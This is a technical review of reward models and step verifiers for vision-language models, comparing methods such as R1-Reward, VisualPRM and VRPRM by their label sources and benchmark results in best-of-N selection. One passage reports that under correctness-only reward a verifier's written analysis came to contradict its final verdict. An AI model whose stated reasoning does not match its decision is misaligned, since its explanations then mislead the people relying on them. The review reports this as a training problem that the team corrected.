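| Average | −1.8 | −0.7 | +0.9 |

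VL-GenRM was the only one of the three that never made results worse, but its gains were small for 16 times the sampling. The scalar model in this comparison was very weak, scoring 49.2% on VL-RewardBench, so its poor results are little evidence of how a well-trained scalar model would perform.

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to compare two answers. It reads both, writes an analysis and ends by choosing "1" or "2". GPT-4o first wrote example analyses for 200,000 pairs, with up to three attempts at each, and the verifier learned to imitate them. The team then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This stage used only the harder pairs, on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed every time.

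If the only reward is for a correct verdict, the analysis can become detached from it. The team saw cases in which the text concluded that the second answer was better and the verdict was "1". They therefore had another model check whether the two agreed, and used this reward:

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term on the right is 1 or 0. A correct verdict that matches a properly formatted analysis earns 2, a correct verdict that contradicts its analysis earns 1.5, and a wrong verdict earns at most 0.5. Consistency counts only when the verdict is correct, so the model gets no extra reward for an analysis that matches a wrong verdict.

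Accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 64.8% after imitation and 71.9% after reinforcement learning. An existing reinforcement learning method, Reinforce++, collapsed during training, so the team added limits on extreme updates. Taking a majority vote among 15 verdicts on the same pair raised accuracy to 76.5%. The team also reports that at least one of the 15 verdicts was correct for nearly every pair, which they see as a sign of untapped potential. However, there are only two possible verdicts, so 15 random guesses would also almost always include the correct one.

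### Where the training labels come from

These five verifiers learned from very different amounts and kinds of data.

| Verifier | Form | Training data | Main sources of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Scalar | Over 1 million pairs | Public datasets, GPT-4o, answer checkers |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Scalar | About 190,000 pairs | Public datasets filtered with GPT-4o, people |
| BaseReward | Scalar | 2.8 million pairs | Seven public datasets of images and text |
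| R1-Reward | Critique, then choice | 200,000 pairs | People for about half, other public datasets |
| VL-GenRM | Critique, then Yes/No | 10,000 samples, then 5,000 per round | Object detectors, larger models |

People can judge almost any kind of answer, but their time is expensive, and they may reward style or length over correctness. Wang, Wang and colleagues used people where automatic labels were least reliable, collecting about 50,000 human comparisons of long solutions in mathematics and science. Written critiques are even harder to collect. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reproduced an earlier critique-writing verifier using critiques from GPT-4o. The verifier performed slightly better with its original human-written critiques, but the team judged these too hard to collect at scale.

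Stronger models are cheaper than human labellers, but their biases and errors carry over into the labels. For the Skywork data, the team discarded pairs on which GPT-4o's judgement was unclear or did not support the existing label. They then trained a temporary reward model and had GPT-4o rewrite the preferred answer wherever its score was low or close to the rejected answer's. The rewriting makes the pairs clearer, but it may also teach the verifier to recognise GPT-4o's style, which would not help it choose among candidates that all come from one generator with a style of its own.

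Answer checkers compare a response with a known solution. Zang and colleagues used them for mathematics and instruction following, where judgments from GPT-4o would have been a poor substitute. Checking only the final answer avoids favoring long or polished responses, but it ignores the reasoning and requires an answer key.

When language models label each other's output, specialised vision models add an independent source of information. For VL-GenRM, a weak model wrote flawed answers, and object detectors listed what was in the picture. The team kept an answer as a bad example if it mentioned an object the detectors did not find. Otherwise, a stronger model checked whether the answer was roughly right. The team also made new bad examples by swapping objects in good answers, such as a deer for a zebra. Checking the pairs raised accuracy on invented content from 70.1% to 78.2%, but accuracy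 on general requests fell from 53.6% to 51.4%. Object detectors cannot tell whether a bar in a chart reaches 20 or 25, and the finished verifier was weak on reasoning, at 58.8%.

An image verifier can be trained without images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained one reward model on 63,000 text-only pairs and another on 2 million image pairs. The text-only model had the higher average on three image benchmarks, 71.5% against 64.0%, which they attribute to the large amount of safety and mathematics material in the text. But an average over benchmarks can hide weakness in the skill that makes a verifier useful for images. On VL-RewardBench's pairs about invented image content, the text-only model scored 62.6% and the image-trained model 95.5%.

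### Scalar and generative verifiers compared

Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that a plain scalar model can match or beat verifiers that write critiques. Their best evidence is a comparison in which they trained each type of verifier on the same 200,000 pairs. One of the benchmarks, Multimodal RewardBench, has about 5,000 pairs and includes safety and programming.

| Form of verifier | VL-RewardBench (category average) | Multimodal RewardBench |
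|---|---|---|
| General model, prompted only | 53.1% | 64.4% |
| Scalar | 75.6% | 64.5% |
| Trained to write "1" or "2" | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique, then a scalar score | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| Long analysis, imitation only | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Long analysis with reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 71.4% | 82.2% |

The scalar model scores higher than R1-Reward on the first benchmark and much lower on the second. Most of the gap on the second comes from safety, where the scalar model scored 42.9% against 99.6%, and from programming, where it scored 49.3% against 79.6%. The scores were closer on questions about images, at 84.3% and 86.5%, and in mathematics, at 78.5% and 83.1%. The claim that a scalar model nearly matches a critique-writing one therefore holds up fairly well for choosing among answers to chart or geometry questions, but not for judging in general.

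Zhang, Yang and colleagues believed that more suitable data would close the remaining gaps. The final BaseReward model, trained on 14 times as many pairs, reached 81.5% on safety, which supports this. On programming it stayed at 50.3%, no better than chance, and the team notes that the training data contained no programming preferences. In the paper's own results, R1-Reward beat BaseReward on Multimodal RewardBench by 82.2% to 72.8%, although the team presents BaseReward in the abstract as the new leader on three benchmarks.

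The R1-Reward paper had reached the opposite conclusion about scalar models, reporting that one with a two-layer head scored only 56.4% on VL-RewardBench. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, got 76.5% from a two-layer head with the same data and the same underlying model. This 20-point difference between two versions of the same baseline is larger than most reported differences between scalar and generative verifiers. It is a good reason to distrust any comparison in which the researchers proposing a new method also trained the baseline.

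The scalar form takes the least compute. To rank eight answers, it processes each one once and generates no text. R1-Reward compares two answers at a time, and its verdict can depend on their order. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues used it to score eight answers, they ran it on all 56 ordered pairs, generating a written analysis for each. Voting among 15 verdicts per pair would require 840 analyses for one question. VL-GenRM takes an intermediate amount of compute because it generates one critique per answer.

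### Verifiers published in 2026

A newer scalar design reduces computation further. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) places all the candidate answers after the image and question in one long sequence, and takes a score from the end of each answer. The network therefore processes the image only once, and it can compare each answer with those before it. With four candidates, this halved the scoring time for images and cut it to about a quarter for video. The training loss raises the best answer's score relative to all the others, and is identical to the Bradley-Terry loss when there are two answers.

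Joint scoring was also more accurate. After training on the same 73,000 examples, it averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks with the model Molmo2-4B, compared with 54.0% for separate scoring. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the difference was only two points. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy with at most four candidates, and long answers would limit how many could be scored together. Their longest training sequences had 24,576 tokens, which 16 answers of 1,500 tokens each would almost fill.

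Their full model, with 4 billion parameters and 436,000 training examples, averaged 71.2%. R1-Reward averaged 66.5%, Skywork-VL Reward 63.0% and IXC-2.5-Reward 61.4%. The comparison leaves out BaseReward, but both papers report three of the same benchmarks, and the new model scores 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on them with less than a sixth of the data. Among open verifiers, then, scalar models have the best reported averages and use the least compute.

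Prompted general models have also improved a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5, without special training as a verifier, averaged 69.5% on the same six benchmarks. One test required picking the response that people had ranked first out of four about an image. GPT-5 scored 87.1% on it, against 62.5% for the new scalar model, though it may have had an advantage because it had written some of the candidate answers. But Molmo2-4B, the model from which Yang and colleagues built their verifier, scored 61.7% on that test with prompting alone. Training on 436,000 examples therefore added less than a point on this test, the image task most like best-of-N, though it added 7.5 points on the equivalent video task.

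Other groups are still developing verifiers that output more than a number. *MSRL* (2026) trains generative verifiers with several stages of reinforcement learning. *Learning What Matters* (2026) presents VL-MDR, which selects the aspects of quality that matter for a given question and combines its judgements on them. VL-MDR ranks among the strongest open models on VL-RewardBench.

Almost all of these comparisons measure accuracy on labelled pairs, and neither the R1-Reward nor the BaseReward team tested its model by reranking a generator's answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests such tests are needed, because a scorer's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it improved best-of-N across eight combinations of captioning and question-answering tasks. The gain depended on the candidate answers, especially on whether the generator's most common answer was already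 reliable.

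## Training verifiers that score each reasoning step

A process reward model learns from solutions in which each step is labeled, and labeling steps by hand takes a lot of work. When Wang, Gao and colleagues built a test set for VisualPRM, 13 people needed three days to label about 27,000 steps. At that pace, the same people would have needed about 220 working days to label the two million steps in the training set. Like most other developers, Wang, Gao and colleagues therefore produce step labels automatically, using an answer key and a lot of computation.

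### Labels from sampled continuations

The usual method scores a step by estimating the chance of reaching the right final answer from it. A model receives the image, the question and the solution up to that step, and writes the rest many times. The share of these continuations that reach the right answer is a Monte Carlo estimate (an estimate from random samples) of that chance. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) credits the method to text-only projects such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM.

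For the training set, VisualPRM400K, Wang, Gao and colleagues sampled four solutions to each question from InternVL2.5 models. They split each solution into at most 12 steps, merging neighbouring steps in longer ones. From each step they sampled 16 continuations and calculated

mc = correct continuations / sampled continuations

They labelled a step correct if mc, the share of successes, was above zero, so one success in 16 was enough. This produced about 400,000 solutions with two million labelled steps, about 10% of which were labelled incorrect. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls the share a soft estimate and the above-zero rule a hard estimate.

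In one published example, the task is to find the date in a scanned letter. The first step only states a plan, and one of its 16 continuations succeeded. Nine succeeded from the step that extracts "11/20" from the letter. The last line gives 11/20 as the final answer, and none of its continuations succeeded. Any continuation of that line would normally keep the same answer, so the answer check evidently did not accept 11/20, although that date appears in the letter. A step's label therefore depends on the generator's skill and the answer check as well as on the step itself.

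### Noise in the labels

A wrong step can pass this test by luck, especially if the error leaves the generator guessing. Suppose the museum question from earlier has four options, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and a solution misreads the March bar as 12. The subtraction then gives 33, which is not an option, so assume that each continuation picks an option at random. The chance that all 16 miss the right one is 0.75^16, or 1%, so the wrong reading gets the label "correct" 99% of the time. If the solution had misread the bar as 20, nearly every continuation would have arrived at 25, and the step would probably have gotten the label "incorrect".

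Requiring more than one success made the verifier slightly worse at all three stricter thresholds that Wang, Gao and colleagues tried. Its F1 score on human-labelled steps, which here gives equal weight to recognising correct steps and recognising wrong ones, fell from 62.0 to between 60.2 and 61.0. Accuracy in best-of-eight fell from 41.1% to between 40.0% and 40.5%.

A likely reason is that a stricter threshold mislabels many correct steps on hard questions before it removes most of the lucky guesses. The table shows the probability of a "correct" label for the wrong step above and for a correct step on a question so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed. The paper gives the lowest of the stricter thresholds as 0.625, probably a misprint for 0.0625.

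| mc must exceed | Successes needed in 16 | Wrong step, random guesses | Correct step, hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 81% |
| 0.0625 | 2 | 94% | 49% |
| 0.125 | 3 | 80% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 37% | 2% |

At the strictest threshold, more than a third of the guesses still pass, while almost every correct step on the hard question fails. In the scanned-letter example, any of the stricter thresholds would label the harmless opening step as wrong. A verifier trained on such labels partly learns to recognise hard questions, which does not help it choose among answers to the same question.

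Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe a more basic mismatch in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. A process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, but continuations estimate the chance of reaching a right answer later, called a value in reinforcement learning. The team compared three sources of labels on text-only mathematics. The table's error-finding score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier located the first error with the share of correct solutions it passed.

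| Source of step labels | Training examples | Error-finding score | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The verifier trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but the ranking is reversed for choosing answers. This is plausible, because best-of-N depends on predicting whether the final answer is right, which is what continuations measure. However, the three accuracies are within one percentage point of each other, and a majority vote did better than all of them, at 66.2%.

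The team then kept only the solutions where the continuations and the judging model placed the error at the same point. About 40% of the data remained, and a verifier trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the model's judgements. On the filtered data, the any-success label worked much better than the share of successes. The two had performed about equally before filtering, which the team attributes to noise hiding the difference.

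### Values from tree search

Tu, Feng and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no label with a value between 0 and 1 that also reflects how far a solution has progressed. Their dataset, ViLReward-73K, contains 73,560 of these values from about 17,000 questions. More than three quarters of the values come from two geometry collections.

The team used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial solutions to each question, rather than sampling continuations separately from each step of a finished solution. In each round, the search selects a branch it has not fully explored, adds possible next steps, and completes a solution from each new step. It then uses the results to update the estimates for all earlier steps on that branch. The search stops after ten rounds, and GPT-4o checks the final answers against the answer key.

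The values follow a formula that Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ReST-MCTS* for text-only problems. The value starts at v₀ = 0, and step k changes it as follows:

wₖ = (1 − vₖ₋₁) / (mₖ + 1) × (1 − 2rₖ)

vₖ = max(vₖ₋₁ + wₖ, 0)

Here mₖ is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach the right answer. Both papers call rₖ a reward, but it works as a penalty. It is 0 if the step leads to a right answer somewhere in the tree and 1 if it does not, so the last factor is +1 or −1. A correct step raises the value by an equal share of the remaining distance to 1. A wrong step lowers the value and leaves m unchanged, because the solution is no closer to the answer. The value cannot rise above 1, and the second line keeps it from falling below 0.

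A correct solution to the museum question has three steps (two readings and a subtraction), with values of 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Sample 4 in the earlier table has both readings right but the subtraction wrong, so its values are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67 − 0.33/2 = 0.50. The wrong last step still has a higher value than the correct first step, so the target mixes correctness with progress. Lucky guesses also remain a problem, because a single successful branch is enough to make a wrong step count as correct.

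Tu, Feng and colleagues added an output layer to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and trained it to predict the values by minimising squared error. They tested this verifier, ViLPRM, on their own benchmark of 600 questions, averaging over four generators and several values of N. The answers it chose were right 31.5% of the time. The untrained 3B model scored 30.2%, and URSA, an 8-billion-parameter step verifier trained on over ten times as much data, scored 30.6%. The gains are small, and the team chose the questions because step scores worked better on them than whole-answer scores.

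ViLPRM also classified 68.8% of human-labelled steps correctly, against 66.5% for VisualPRM, but about 68% of the steps in that test set are correct, so a verifier that accepted every step would do almost as well. These results show that a small model can learn something useful from tree-search values, but not that the values are better training labels than VisualPRM's, because the two verifiers also differ in their underlying models and training questions.

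### Labels from a judging model

Ong, Pala and colleagues built another dataset, VL-PRM300K, to address the noise in labels based on search and continuations. They used GPT-4.1 to generate five solutions to each question, each with perception steps that describe the image, followed by reasoning steps. They sampled 16 continuations from each step, but took the final labels from OpenAI's o4-mini, which judged whether each step was correct given the image, the question and the solution so far.

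The dataset has about 290,000 solutions and 1.32 million steps, of which 17% are labelled wrong. For solutions with errors, the labels from o4-mini and from continuations agreed only about 20% of the time. This alone does not show which labels were right, but verifiers trained on o4-mini's labels performed better overall, even when the threshold for the continuation labels was raised from 0 to 0.5 and 0.9. Using a judging model still replaces one source of error with another. For example, o4-mini will label a misreading "correct" if it misses the same unlabelled gridline as the generator.

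About 86% of the wrong steps were perception errors. To test what these labels add, the team trained a second version of each verifier without the examples containing perception errors. They tested both versions on 2,000 descriptions of puzzle images, half of them accurate and half with one small detail changed by GPT-4.1. The 7-billion-parameter verifier had an F1 score of 70.3 with perception labels and 33.3 without them. A verifier that accepted every description would also score 33.3.

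Perception labels also helped the verifier choose answers. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the generator, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 50.0% without a verifier, 51.5% with the verifier trained without perception labels, and 54.0% with the full version. The difference was smaller for generators with 27 or 32 billion parameters, which the team attributes to those models' better perception.

This comparison may exaggerate the importance of perception labels themselves, because leaving out the perception errors removed most of the examples of wrong steps, which would probably make any verifier worse. It is still good evidence that a verifier does not learn to catch misreadings from reasoning errors alone. More than two thirds of the solutions concern puzzles made of abstract shapes, so the balance of errors could be quite different for charts or photographs.

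### What the verifier learns to predict

VisualPRM's training data is formatted as a chat. The first message contains the image, the question and the first step, and each later message adds one step. The model learns to reply to each message with "+" if the step is correct or "−" if it is wrong.

Wang, Gao and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which label is right. A value target labels a step by whether a right answer is still reachable, meaning that mc is above zero. An advantage target labels a step better, equal or worse by comparing mc with its value at the previous step, to show whether the step improved the chance of success. The value target did better, with an F1 score of 62.0 against 55.0 and best-of-eight accuracy of 41.1% against 37.4%, even though the advantage target should be more informative because it isolates what the step itself contributed.

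The team blames noise in the labels, and a calculation supports this. Suppose the generator succeeds half the time both before and after a step. If we sample 16 continuations from each point, the two sets will have the same number of successes only 14% of the time. The other 86% of the time, the step is labeled "better" or "worse" by chance.

Developers also have to decide what to do with the steps after the first error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues discard them, as do Ong, Pala and colleagues, because the solution has already gone wrong. Discarding them can also save computation. OmegaPRM finds the first error by binary search. It tests a step near the middle by sampling continuations from it, then searches later steps if any continuation succeeds, or earlier steps if they all fail. For a solution with 12 steps, this takes about four tests instead of 12.

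Wang, Gao and colleagues trained on every step, including those after an error, because newer models sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes. This raised the F1 score from 61.6 to 62.0 and best-of-eight accuracy from 40.6% to 41.1%. These differences are too small to show whether training on every step is better, especially for generators that rarely correct themselves.

VisualPRM scores a new solution in a single pass through the network, without generating any text. The input contains the whole solution, with a "+" already in place as the verdict on each step. The network gives the probability of "+" at each of these positions, and that probability is the step's score. This is much faster than prompting a general model to write a judgement of each step. Because the verdicts are filled in beforehand, the network scores each step with all the earlier ones marked "+", even those to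 which it gave a low probability.

### Reasoning about the solution before scoring it

In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a step verifier that first writes a short analysis of the whole solution. It then outputs 1 or 0 for each step in order, and the probability of 1 is the step's score. Because the analysis covers the whole solution, the verifier can take later steps into account when it judges an early one. Writing the analysis once and reusing it for every step also takes less computation than reasoning afresh about each step.

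The team reused VisualPRM400K but excluded its uncertain labels from training. They labelled a step wrong if mc was at most 0.125 and correct if it was at least 0.75, and did not train on the steps in between. A single strict threshold would have labelled all of those uncertain steps wrong. Excluding them also removes most lucky guesses. In the four-option example above, a wrong step would need 12 successes in 16 to count as correct, which random guessing almost never produces. However, a correct step on a very hard question can still be labelled wrong.

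For the first stage of training, another model, Kimi-K2.6, analysed each solution and judged its steps. The team allowed up to three attempts and kept an analysis only if its judgements matched all the confident continuation labels. They accepted 83% of examples with every step correct, but only 47% of those with a wrong step. Some rejections were for bad formatting, but the gap suggests that Kimi's judgements about errors often differed from the continuation labels, much as o4-mini's did. The final set was small, with 1,378 solutions and about 5,600 step labels.

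The second stage was reinforcement learning on 40,000 solutions without written analyses. For each solution, the verifier wrote 16 analyses, each with a set of scores. The reward depended mainly on how well the scores matched the labels, with equal weight on correct and wrong steps. Small additional terms rewarded the right format and an analysis of moderate length.

The table shows F1 scores on the same human-labelled steps that Wang, Gao and colleagues used.

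| Verifier | With analysis | Without analysis |
|---|---|---|
| VRPRM after the first stage | 66.8 | 61.6 |
| VRPRM after both stages | 69.2 | 65.5 |
| VisualPRM, retested | – | 62.2 |

Writing the analysis improved the score after both stages. The final model took 2.1 seconds per solution with the analysis and 0.55 seconds without it, while VisualPRM took 0.4 seconds. Chen, Yue and colleagues also report best-of-eight gains of more than 20 points, far larger than those of other step verifiers.

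The VRPRM team credits the second-stage improvement to reinforcement learning, because supervised training on the same pool lowered the score to 61.2. But the team trained the supervised version without written analyses and then tested it with them, so part of its decline may come from losing practice at writing them. It is also unclear how much VRPRM gains from its newer underlying model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, since VisualPRM uses a different one. The team says the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data.

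The training prompts included the correct answer, which the test prompts omitted. During training, the verifier could therefore find some errors by comparing the solution with that answer instead of checking it against the image. The F1 scores show that it still judges steps well without the answer, but training without it might have worked better.

### Newer approaches from 2026

Labels from continuations also depend on which model writes the continuations. A step from which a strong model succeeds 80% of the time may lead a weaker one to the right answer only 30% of the time. A verifier trained on the strong model's results will then be too optimistic about the weaker model's steps. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this from ordinary prediction error:

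score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the chance of success for the model that wrote the training continuations, and q₂ is the same chance for the generator in use. More training data can reduce the first difference on the right-hand side but not the second.

BayesianPRM is a verifier with several scoring heads on one shared network. Another small network estimates which heads are most reliable for the current step and gives them more weight. Each weight is then multiplied by exp(−score/β), which shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores. A smaller β makes this shift stronger. For example, if two equally reliable heads give scores of 0.9 and 0.5, a plain average is 0.70. With β = 0.4, the weights become 27% and 73%, and the combined score falls to 0.61.

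When trained on data from VisualPRM400K, this method reduced the average squared error of the predicted chances of success by 17% compared with a standard step verifier. Best-of-16 accuracy rose by much less, from 55.0% to 56.5%, which is unsurprising because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. The correction should matter more for systems that use the score itself, for instance to decide how many samples to draw for a question.

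Another project, Athena-PRM, deals with the same dependence when choosing training data. According to Chen, Yue and colleagues, it filters step labels by whether continuations from a weak and a strong model agree. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes a verifier that lists the visual facts each step relies on, compares them with evidence extracted from the image, and adjusts the step's score based on how well they match.

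Developers can also insert errors at known positions. For *StructReward* (2026), a language model rewrites exactly one step in a solution that reached the right answer, so no continuations are needed to locate the error. The method also reuses step labels from VisualPRM by matching intermediate results in new solutions to those in labelled ones. It uses these labels to train generators without a separate verifier model during that training.

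*A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026) uses no learned step labels. Several existing models, each specialised in one kind of evidence, judge a step, and the method tests whether they can reach a stable agreement about it. This removes the noise from continuations, but agreement is only useful if the models make different mistakes, because if they all misread the same gridline, they will agree on a wrong step.

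## Turning scores into a choice, and the gains measured

The rule that combines a verifier's step scores into one number can change which answer best-of-N returns.

### Combining the step scores

Suppose two solutions to the museum question each have four steps: finding the scale, reading the June bar, reading the March bar and subtracting. Solution A misreads the March bar as 20 and gets 25. The verifier scores its steps 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90. Solution B gets the correct answer, 20, but is poorly explained, and its steps score 0.70, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.75.

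| Rule | Solution A (wrong) | Solution B (correct) | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.73 | A |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.75 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.72 | B |
| Mean of the last two steps | 0.60 | 0.73 | B |

The minimum suits problems in which one error ruins the answer, but it depends on a single score. If the verifier had given 0.30 to a correct reading by mistake, taking the minimum would have led to rejecting a good solution. The mean is less sensitive to such mistakes, but filler can inflate it. Four more steps that only restate the question, each scoring 0.95, would raise solution A's mean from 0.78 to 0.86.

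Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, has the opposite bias, towards solutions with fewer steps. A solution whose steps all score 0.95 gets 0.81 if it has four steps and 0.54 if it has twelve. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, removes this effect of length and still penalises a low score more than the ordinary mean does.

Wang, Gao and colleagues compared three of these rules, using VisualPRM to choose among eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B. Averaged over seven benchmarks, accuracy was 41.1% with the mean, 40.4% with the minimum and 35.9% with the maximum. It was 32.8% with a single answer and 33.0% with a random pick from the eight. The maximum did badly because most solutions have an early step that scores close to 1, so their maximum scores barely differ.

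The mean's lead over the minimum is small, but it also did better in the other two versions of the verifier that the team tested with all three rules. The team compares averaging to an ensemble, in which the errors of individual scores partly cancel. Another possible reason is that the training labels depend on whether sampled continuations can still reach the right answer, so the steps after a real error should tend to score low as well. A single low score between high ones, as in solution A, is therefore more likely to be a scoring mistake, and the mean gives it less weight than the minimum does.

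No rule for combining step scores can make up for bad ones. Tu, Feng and colleagues show two solutions to a question about the perimeter of a parallelogram, which the answer key gives as 44. The URSA verifier scored the steps of a wrong solution 0.92, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.81, and those of the correct one 0.93, 0.93 and 0.30. Choosing by the mean, minimum or last score selects the wrong solution. Only the maximum selects the correct one, by less than 0.01.

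### Using scores to weight a vote

A system can also combine scores with majority voting by adding up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and returning the answer with the highest total. In the earlier example with five samples, the three that answered 25 scored 0.74, 0.69 and 0.61, for a total of 2.04. The one that gave the correct answer, 20, scored 0.82, so the weighted vote returns 25, the same wrong answer as the plain vote. The correct answer would have won if the verifier had scored the three misreadings much lower, for instance at 0.25 each.

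*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* describes a variant that averages the scores of matching answers instead of adding them. In this example, the averages are 0.68 for the answer 25 and 0.82 for the answer 20, so averaging returns the correct answer. However, averaging ignores how often each answer occurs, so an answer that appears once with a score of 0.82 would beat one that appears twelve times with an average of 0.80. Adding the scores is therefore safer when the verifier is noisy and the generator's most common answer is usually right.

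### VisualPRM's gains across generators

Wang, Gao and colleagues tested VisualPRM with six generators, using the mean of the step scores to choose among eight answers. Five of the seven benchmarks test mathematics, one tests logic, and one, MMMU, tests university-level subject knowledge. InternVL2.5-8B scored 41.2% in the main results, slightly higher than in the comparison of rules.

| Generator | One answer | Best of eight | Gain in points |
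|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 45.1% | 3.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8% | 41.2% | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9% | 45.8% | 8.9 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4% | 50.7% | 6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0% | 51.9% | 5.9 |

An 8-billion-parameter verifier improved the answers of a generator almost ten times its size. For that generator, the gain ranged from 0.7 points on MMMU to 12.1 on DynaMath, a mathematics benchmark. The small gain on MMMU is plausible, since a verifier that lacks specialist knowledge cannot check answers that depend on it. Some of the single-answer results came from a public leaderboard, so differences in prompting may account for part of the gains.

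The gain also depends on how much the answers vary. With InternVL2.5-8B, accuracy was 40.5% at a temperature of 0.3, 41.1% at 0.7, 40.9% at 1.0 and 38.6% at 1.3. At low temperatures the eight answers are too similar for selection to help much, and at high temperatures too few of them are right.

To test whether step scores helped, the team trained an outcome reward model on nearly the same data, merging the steps of each solution into one and giving it a single label. The table compares this model with VisualPRM and majority voting.

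| Selection method | InternVL2.5-8B, N = 8 | InternVL2.5-8B, N = 128 | MiniCPM-V2.6, N = 8 | MiniCPM-V2.6, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 38.8% | 40.9% | 33.2% | 35.5% |
| Outcome reward model | 39.7% | 39.7% | 35.8% | 38.2% |
| VisualPRM | 41.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 40.4% |

VisualPRM's lead over the outcome model grew from 1.5 points at eight samples to 4.3 at 128 with InternVL2.5-8B, but only from 1.7 to 2.2 with MiniCPM-V2.6. With InternVL2.5-8B, the outcome model scored no higher at 128 samples than at eight, although it had risen to 40.4% at 64.

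### Prompted scorers in the ViLBench experiment

Tu, Feng and colleagues got a different result with models not trained as verifiers. GPT-4o wrote 16 solutions to each question, and seven vision-language models scored them. The scorers were GPT-4o itself and six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes, Qwen2-VL, InternVL2.5, LLaVA-OneVision and InternLM-XComposer2.5). The team prompted each model to score every step from 1 to 5 based on its relevance, coherence, accuracy and clarity. They used the last step's score as the outcome score and the average over all steps as the process score.

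Of the five benchmarks they used, MathVista and MathVerse test mathematics with images, MMStar and MMMU Pro cover a wider range of reasoning, and RealWorldQA has questions about everyday scenes. Averaged over the seven scorers, process scores did better than outcome scores by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA, while outcome scores did better on each of the other four benchmarks, by an average of 0.3 points. But it is doubtful that selection helped on RealWorldQA, because with 16 candidates only four of the seven scorers improved on GPT-4o's single answer.

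The team also tried averaging only the last few steps on MMStar and MathVista, and got the best results with the last two or four. Averaging the last two beat the outcome score by 0.41 points on MMStar and 0.57 on MathVista, or about six questions on each benchmark. The team tested five settings on the same questions, and a difference this small could easily be chance. The idea still makes sense, because early steps are right in most solutions and so don't help much in choosing between them, while a verifier that reads the whole solution so far can account for earlier errors when it scores a late step.

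The team chose ViLBench's 600 questions from these five benchmarks, favouring those on which process scoring beat outcome scoring by a wide margin in average accuracy when the six open scorers judged GPT-4o's answers. They then tested three of the scorers on answers from four generators. Process scoring led by 3.0 points on answers from GPT-4o, 0.9 on those from InternVL2.5-8B and 0.3 on those from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the two methods tied on those from OpenAI's o1. The 3.0-point lead probably owes a lot to the use of GPT-4o's answers to select the questions. The other generators are a fairer test, and process scoring had almost no advantage on their answers.

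### Scoring during or after generation

A verifier can also guide a solution while the generator is still writing it. Ong, Pala and colleagues compared three ways of using their step verifiers:

- In guided greedy search, the generator proposes several versions of the next step, the verifier picks the best, and the generator continues from there.
- In step-score aggregation, the generator writes complete solutions and the verifier averages their step scores.
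- In one-shot search, the verifier reads each complete solution as if it were a single step and gives it one score.

Guided greedy search consistently performed worst. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, a set of algorithmic reasoning puzzles, it sometimes did worse than the generator alone. The team suggests that the highest-scoring step may not lead to the best solution, and that earlier errors carry over. Greedy search also commits to one path, so one bad choice by the verifier affects everything that follows, whereas the other candidates are still available when the verifier chooses among complete solutions.

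One-shot search did best, beating step-score aggregation by 2 to 3 points, even though the verifiers were trained only on step labels. The team found that averaging step scores led the verifier to accept more wrong solutions. But when they tested VisualPRM on the same tasks, one-shot search scored about one point lower than averaging.

### Why the results on step scores differ

Training probably explains most of the difference between VisualPRM and the ViLBench experiment. When Wang, Gao and colleagues prompted InternVL2.5-8B to judge steps without further training, it labelled most steps correct and gave most solutions similar scores. Using it to choose among eight answers gave 33.2% accuracy, barely better than a random pick. The 78-billion-parameter version reached only 34.2%. Averaging more scores like these adds little information. Tu, Feng and colleagues likewise suggest that current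 models have been trained mainly on visual understanding and not on scoring steps. Their prompt may also have made the scores worse, because a clear and relevant step can earn a good score even if it misreads the image.

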